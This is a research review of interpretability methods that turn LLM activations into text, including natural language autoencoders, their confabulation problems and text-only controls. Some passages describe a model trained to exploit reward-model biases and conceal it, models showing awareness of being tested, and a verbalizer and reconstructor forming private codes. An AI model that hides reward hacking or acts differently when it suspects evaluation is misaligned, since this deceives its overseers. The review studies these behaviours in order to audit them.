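An external pipeline needs several passages that activate the same feature. A complete activation has no such set of passages, because the model computed it at one token in one context. For example, the activation at "Paris" in "She flew to Paris" might represent a city, France, air travel and a prediction that the sentence is about to end. Activations from other passages may represent some of these, but hardly any will represent them all.

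This leaves the usual scores without a clear target. Detection and fuzzing require passages that count as active, and generation scoring requires a rule for deciding whether a new text succeeds. Researchers can treat the activation as a direction and measure its dot product with other activations, as in the simulation tests of the fine-tuned Llama. But tokens with a high dot product may share only the strongest part of the original activation.

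Of the two remaining external methods, one runs the activation through an SAE whose features already have labels and lists the labels of the features active at that token. The list can only contain concepts the SAE learned, and any wrong label carries over. The other method uses a language model that reads the text up to that token and answers questions about it, without the activation. This model has the same input as the model under study, so it can often work out the topic, the likely next words and even the likely behaviour.

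### Verbalizer and reconstructor

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a vector that should be close to the original activation.

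If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$ the reconstructor's output, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},z}\big[\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\|_2^2\big], \qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}.$$

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than one that always outputs the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what always outputting the average would give.

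Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so training began with a warm start. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise snippets of text, focusing on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then paired each summary with the activation at the snippet's last token. Fine-tuning both copies on these pairs gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. As with the feature explainers, the first training texts come from an external model that reads passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

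The main stage needs no summaries. For the open models, it repeats these steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector. The closer the vector is to the original, the higher the description's reward.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its style after the warm start.
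4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the original activations as targets.

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Copying the input word for word could also score well, since the original model computes the activation from that text. The length limit prevents complete copying from long contexts, though some descriptions quote whole sentences.

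Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Meng and colleagues' explainer for features of the same model needed about eight GPU-hours on older hardware. Each description is also hundreds of tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

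### True and false claims

In one case study, a description was informative but partly wrong. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model had already chosen its rhyme. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. But the same description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

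To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

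False claims were common in the descriptions, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the method, calls wrong descriptions its most important limitation. A reader can easily catch errors about the text by checking it, but errors about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation before trusting a finding.

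The descriptions became more informative over the course of training, as measured by five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests, so they use them only to compare NLAs with one another.

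They also fine-tuned the verbalizer to answer questions, as activation oracles do. It did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But a simpler starting point, a model trained to reproduce the text just before an activation, was often as good and took less compute.

### The auditing game

The strongest comparison with other tools is an auditing game. Researchers trained the target, a version of Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the 52 biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, talks to the target, uses whichever tools the researchers provide and writes a report. The auditor wins if the report shows that the target knows it is exploiting documented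 biases.

According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Those tools included an SAE from the same layer, also trained on generic text. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An NLA can describe that idea in words without having a specific feature for it.

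The auditor with an NLA still fails at least 85% of the time, and the NLA's advantage depends on the setting. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which include the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of biases auditors found. Part of the advantage may come from the grading rules, because the researchers added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals after finding that an earlier version undervalued it. They finalized the new rules before grading all the runs.

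Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers generate descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and count the transcript if any description mentions an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In a test of destructive coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards this awareness and fell when they steered it away.

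These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On a blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model said it suspected a test, probably because the 50 random tokens missed the relevant part of a long answer.

### What a high reconstruction score shows

A description needs only to lead the reconstructor to the right vector, so it can score well despite false claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter to the score. He used an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen 2.5 7B and a score based on the cosine between the original and the rebuilt vector:

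$$\tilde r(z)=\frac{\cos(\hat{\mathbf h}(z),\mathbf h)-c_0}{1-c_0}, \qquad \Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The constant $c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, so $\tilde r$ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. To produce $z_{\neg c}$, a language model changes one claim $c$ to a false alternative and leaves everything else unchanged. If the score barely falls, the reconstruction didn't depend on that claim.

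The descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%. These are lower bounds, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, Dingeto recovered it only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would become about 7.5%.

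Changing the whole description shows what the reconstructor does use:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words in random order | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |
| The input text itself | 0.27 |

The score changes little under rewording but falls when content words are removed, so it depends mainly on the general meaning. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing does little damage. Many of the specific facts may be missing from the activation, since a simple classifier recovered them from it only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance. If so, the verbalizer would have to leave them out or make them up.

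The last row also shows why reconstruction can't fairly compare an NLA with an external description. The input text contains every fact the model had, yet it scores only 0.27, partly because the reconstructor learned to read the verbalizer's style, though Dingeto thinks this explains only a minor part of the gap. For a fairer test, researchers could train a separate reconstructor on descriptions written by a model that reads the text.

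Dingeto also found false wording that the reconstruction does depend on. He trained small models on template stories, where every fact was known, and then trained an NLA on each model. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the description put Mia at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "mirror" with another wrong object lowered the score by 0.11, so the reconstructor had learned to treat the false word as a signal. Private codes of this kind appeared in all five standard runs. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. This test takes little compute and would suit larger NLAs, though the results from small models don't show that larger NLAs have the same problem.

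His remedy is to train the model under study further, so that it keeps chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Researchers can then use the classifier to check the verbalizer's claims. The extra training removed the codes from the template stories. In a small pretrained model, the verbalizer's statements about the chosen content were true 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires training that model further.

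*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) makes the general argument without new experiments. It distinguishes words that identify an activation from words that describe what it does. In its example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The two quoted words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. A false account of the state's purpose could then score as well as the true one, provided it doesn't move the reconstructed vector away from the target.

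One objection is that statements about purpose can affect the reconstruction. In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user requested an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a vector that made the model choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but say that the edit selected a different region of activation space, and that the evidence about what the state does came from the model's subsequent behaviour, not the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it means the reconstructor can help researchers test a description by turning an edited claim into a vector they can try on the model.

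Šekrst and Geld propose separating claims about purpose from the rest of an NLA's description, testing a sample of them by intervention and labeling the untested ones as hypotheses. They would also report the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses and had warned that the training objective doesn't require them to be true, so the two groups agree on much of this. They differ more over evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same manipulations as a belief about being tested. The experiments show that the model represents some difference between tests and real use, but not that the NLA has described that difference correctly.

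### Better reconstruction with more unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that descriptions became less accurate during training, though the reverse might be expected if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They used Anthropic's recipe to train NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B, and scored the descriptions at many points during training. One judge compared each claim with the text up to the activation. Another saw only the description and counted writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

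An index that averages the growth in unsupported claims and the growth in writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations overstate what the study shows about confabulation alone, because the index also includes writing defects. The separate measures of unsupported content rose by up to 11 points.

The descriptions also became more useful. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answered a question about one text, once with its own description and once with the other text's description. The score is

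$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid \text{own description})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid \text{other description})}.$$

A description that says only that somebody lent a book would score zero. The average score was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. At 1.2, the correct answer is typically about three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one, and at 2.4 it is about eleven times as probable.

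One example suggests how a false claim can still be useful. A text gives the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description contained three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but their spelling resembles the true surname, which may bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported a roughly flat rate of false claims for Claude models. The two studies used different models, judges and definitions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. That could include a correct statement about what the model expects next, so their percentages aren't simply rates of false claims.

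Part of the problem may lie in how the reward treats uncertainty. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible error for a description is

$$\min_{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{u}\|_2^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,\|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}\mid z]\|.$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward.

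Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the description. In the example, knowing that the direction is left or right now helps, because the noisy vector provides a hint about which of the two it is. This table compares the methods, with "unsupported" including claims that contradict the text:

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
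|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Anthropic's release | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Standard, retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Anthropic's release | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Standard, retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard, retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

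Flow-NLA keeps the classification accuracy and reduces unsupported claims by 9 to 17 points compared with the retrained standard version, but most of its claims are still unsupported. Useful wording still raises the new reward, whether or not it is true. Lek and colleagues also relied entirely on automated judges.

### The text-only control

The tests in which NLAs do well mostly concern the input text, which the researchers already have. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in September 2025) examined this problem for two earlier methods. This is a different group from the one that fine-tuned Llama on feature labels. The first method, Patchscopes, uses a single activation and no fine-tuning. The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the activations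 of all the tokens at one layer.

The standard test uses simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. The target model reads a text that mentions the country, and the explainer has to produce "dollar" from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

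| Model | Text only | LIT, all tokens | Patchscopes, one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beats the text-only model on average, even though Patchscopes is scored as correct if any of its many outputs contains the answer. The activations may still have contained the fact, but the test can't show that the explainer got it from them. The explainer could have recovered the country from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

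The researchers showed this is possible by training a model to rebuild the input text from activations. When the model used all the tokens' activations, an ordinary Llama that read the rebuilt text averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. When the model used only one activation from layer 15, the Llama averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.10 for Patchscopes at that layer.

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned but the explainer hasn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues therefore trained the target on biographies of invented people. When the people's attributes fitted their names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time and the text-only model 36%. These scores fell to 3% and 2% when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When the names and attributes were all made up, every method scored zero, although the target had learned the facts. LIT's earlier correct answers were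 apparently guesses based on the names.

The reverse test used an explainer that knew the made-up people and a target that didn't. A faithful explainer should score zero, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Guessing may account for some of this, because the training data had at most ten possible answers per attribute. The result still suggests the explainer was using its own knowledge.

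The text-only control that follows from these results has three steps:

1. Give a capable model the same text that the target had, up to the same token, and ask the same question without the activation or its description.
2. Ask again with the description added. The gain over the first answer is what the description contributes.
3. Repeat step 2 with a description from another activation, to check that the gain doesn't come from having more text to work with.

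A task passes if the description produces a clear gain. None of the studies here runs all three steps, but their results indicate which tasks could pass:

| Task | Reader of the text alone | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts, Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 with LIT |
| Anthropic's five tests with known answers | Probably high, by the researchers' own account | Improves during training |
| Facts about made-up people | 0 | 0 |
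| Evaluation awareness | Not tested | Higher on tests than in real use |
| Auditing game, no training data | Under 3%, even with other tools | 12–15% with an NLA |

Only the auditing game shows a clear gain from NLAs. The auditor without an NLA could talk to the target without limit, but it rarely found the cause. The facts about made-up people are a good test that no method has passed. For evaluation awareness, a model could read each transcript and judge whether it looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking the target itself such a question afterwards, but preferred NLAs because the target might draw new conclusions from the full text or might not answer honestly.

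Even the auditing result doesn't show that the information came from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the target, so it had already been trained on the documents about the invented study. It could have produced the idea of reward-model bias from its own weights, as LIT apparently did with the made-up people. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general idea, which suggests that the activation does matter. A more direct test would be to build an NLA from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and apply it to the target's activations. For an auditor, the source may not matter much, since the knowledge is in the target's weights either way.

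### An agent that retrieves similar activations

An external explainer can also look for substitutes for the missing activating examples. In July 2026, *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduced HARP, a GPT-4o mini agent that does this without training. HARP searches 26 million stored activations of Gemma 2 9B, taken from about 3,900 documents and kept with their surrounding text. Given a new activation, but not the text it came from, HARP retrieves the most similar stored activations and looks for a common theme. It then averages the vectors that share this theme, removes the direction of that average from the new activation and searches again with what is left. For the "Paris" activation, it might first find passages about cities and then passages about flights.

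Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and with a pipeline that summarises labelled SAE features. Each method had to name the five main concepts in each text from two collections, US bill summaries and Wikipedia paragraphs. A language model judged how many of the text's main concepts each list covered and how important the listed concepts were. HARP scored highest on both measures in both collections, with reported gains in coverage of 1.9 and 1.6 times. Of the oracle's concepts, 24% for the bills and 31% for the Wikipedia texts duplicated earlier ones.

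The comparison doesn't establish how well the methods describe single activations, because Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text. Averaging emphasizes themes that run through the whole passage, and the oracle may not have been trained for such averages. HARP also did badly on the bills at first, because its database contained few legal documents. The researchers added some that didn't overlap with the test texts, but made no similar adjustment to the other methods. They fairly present the ability to add documents as an advantage of retrieval, but doing so only for HARP makes the scores for the bills less comparable.

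This task would also fail the text-only control, since a model that reads the bill could list its main concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that HARP also matched or beat the trained methods at extracting secrets from fine-tuned models. This is harder because the model doesn't state the secret, though a reader might still guess it from hints in the text. They conclude that current trained methods don't find more than retrieval can recover from similar data, but they did not test an NLA.
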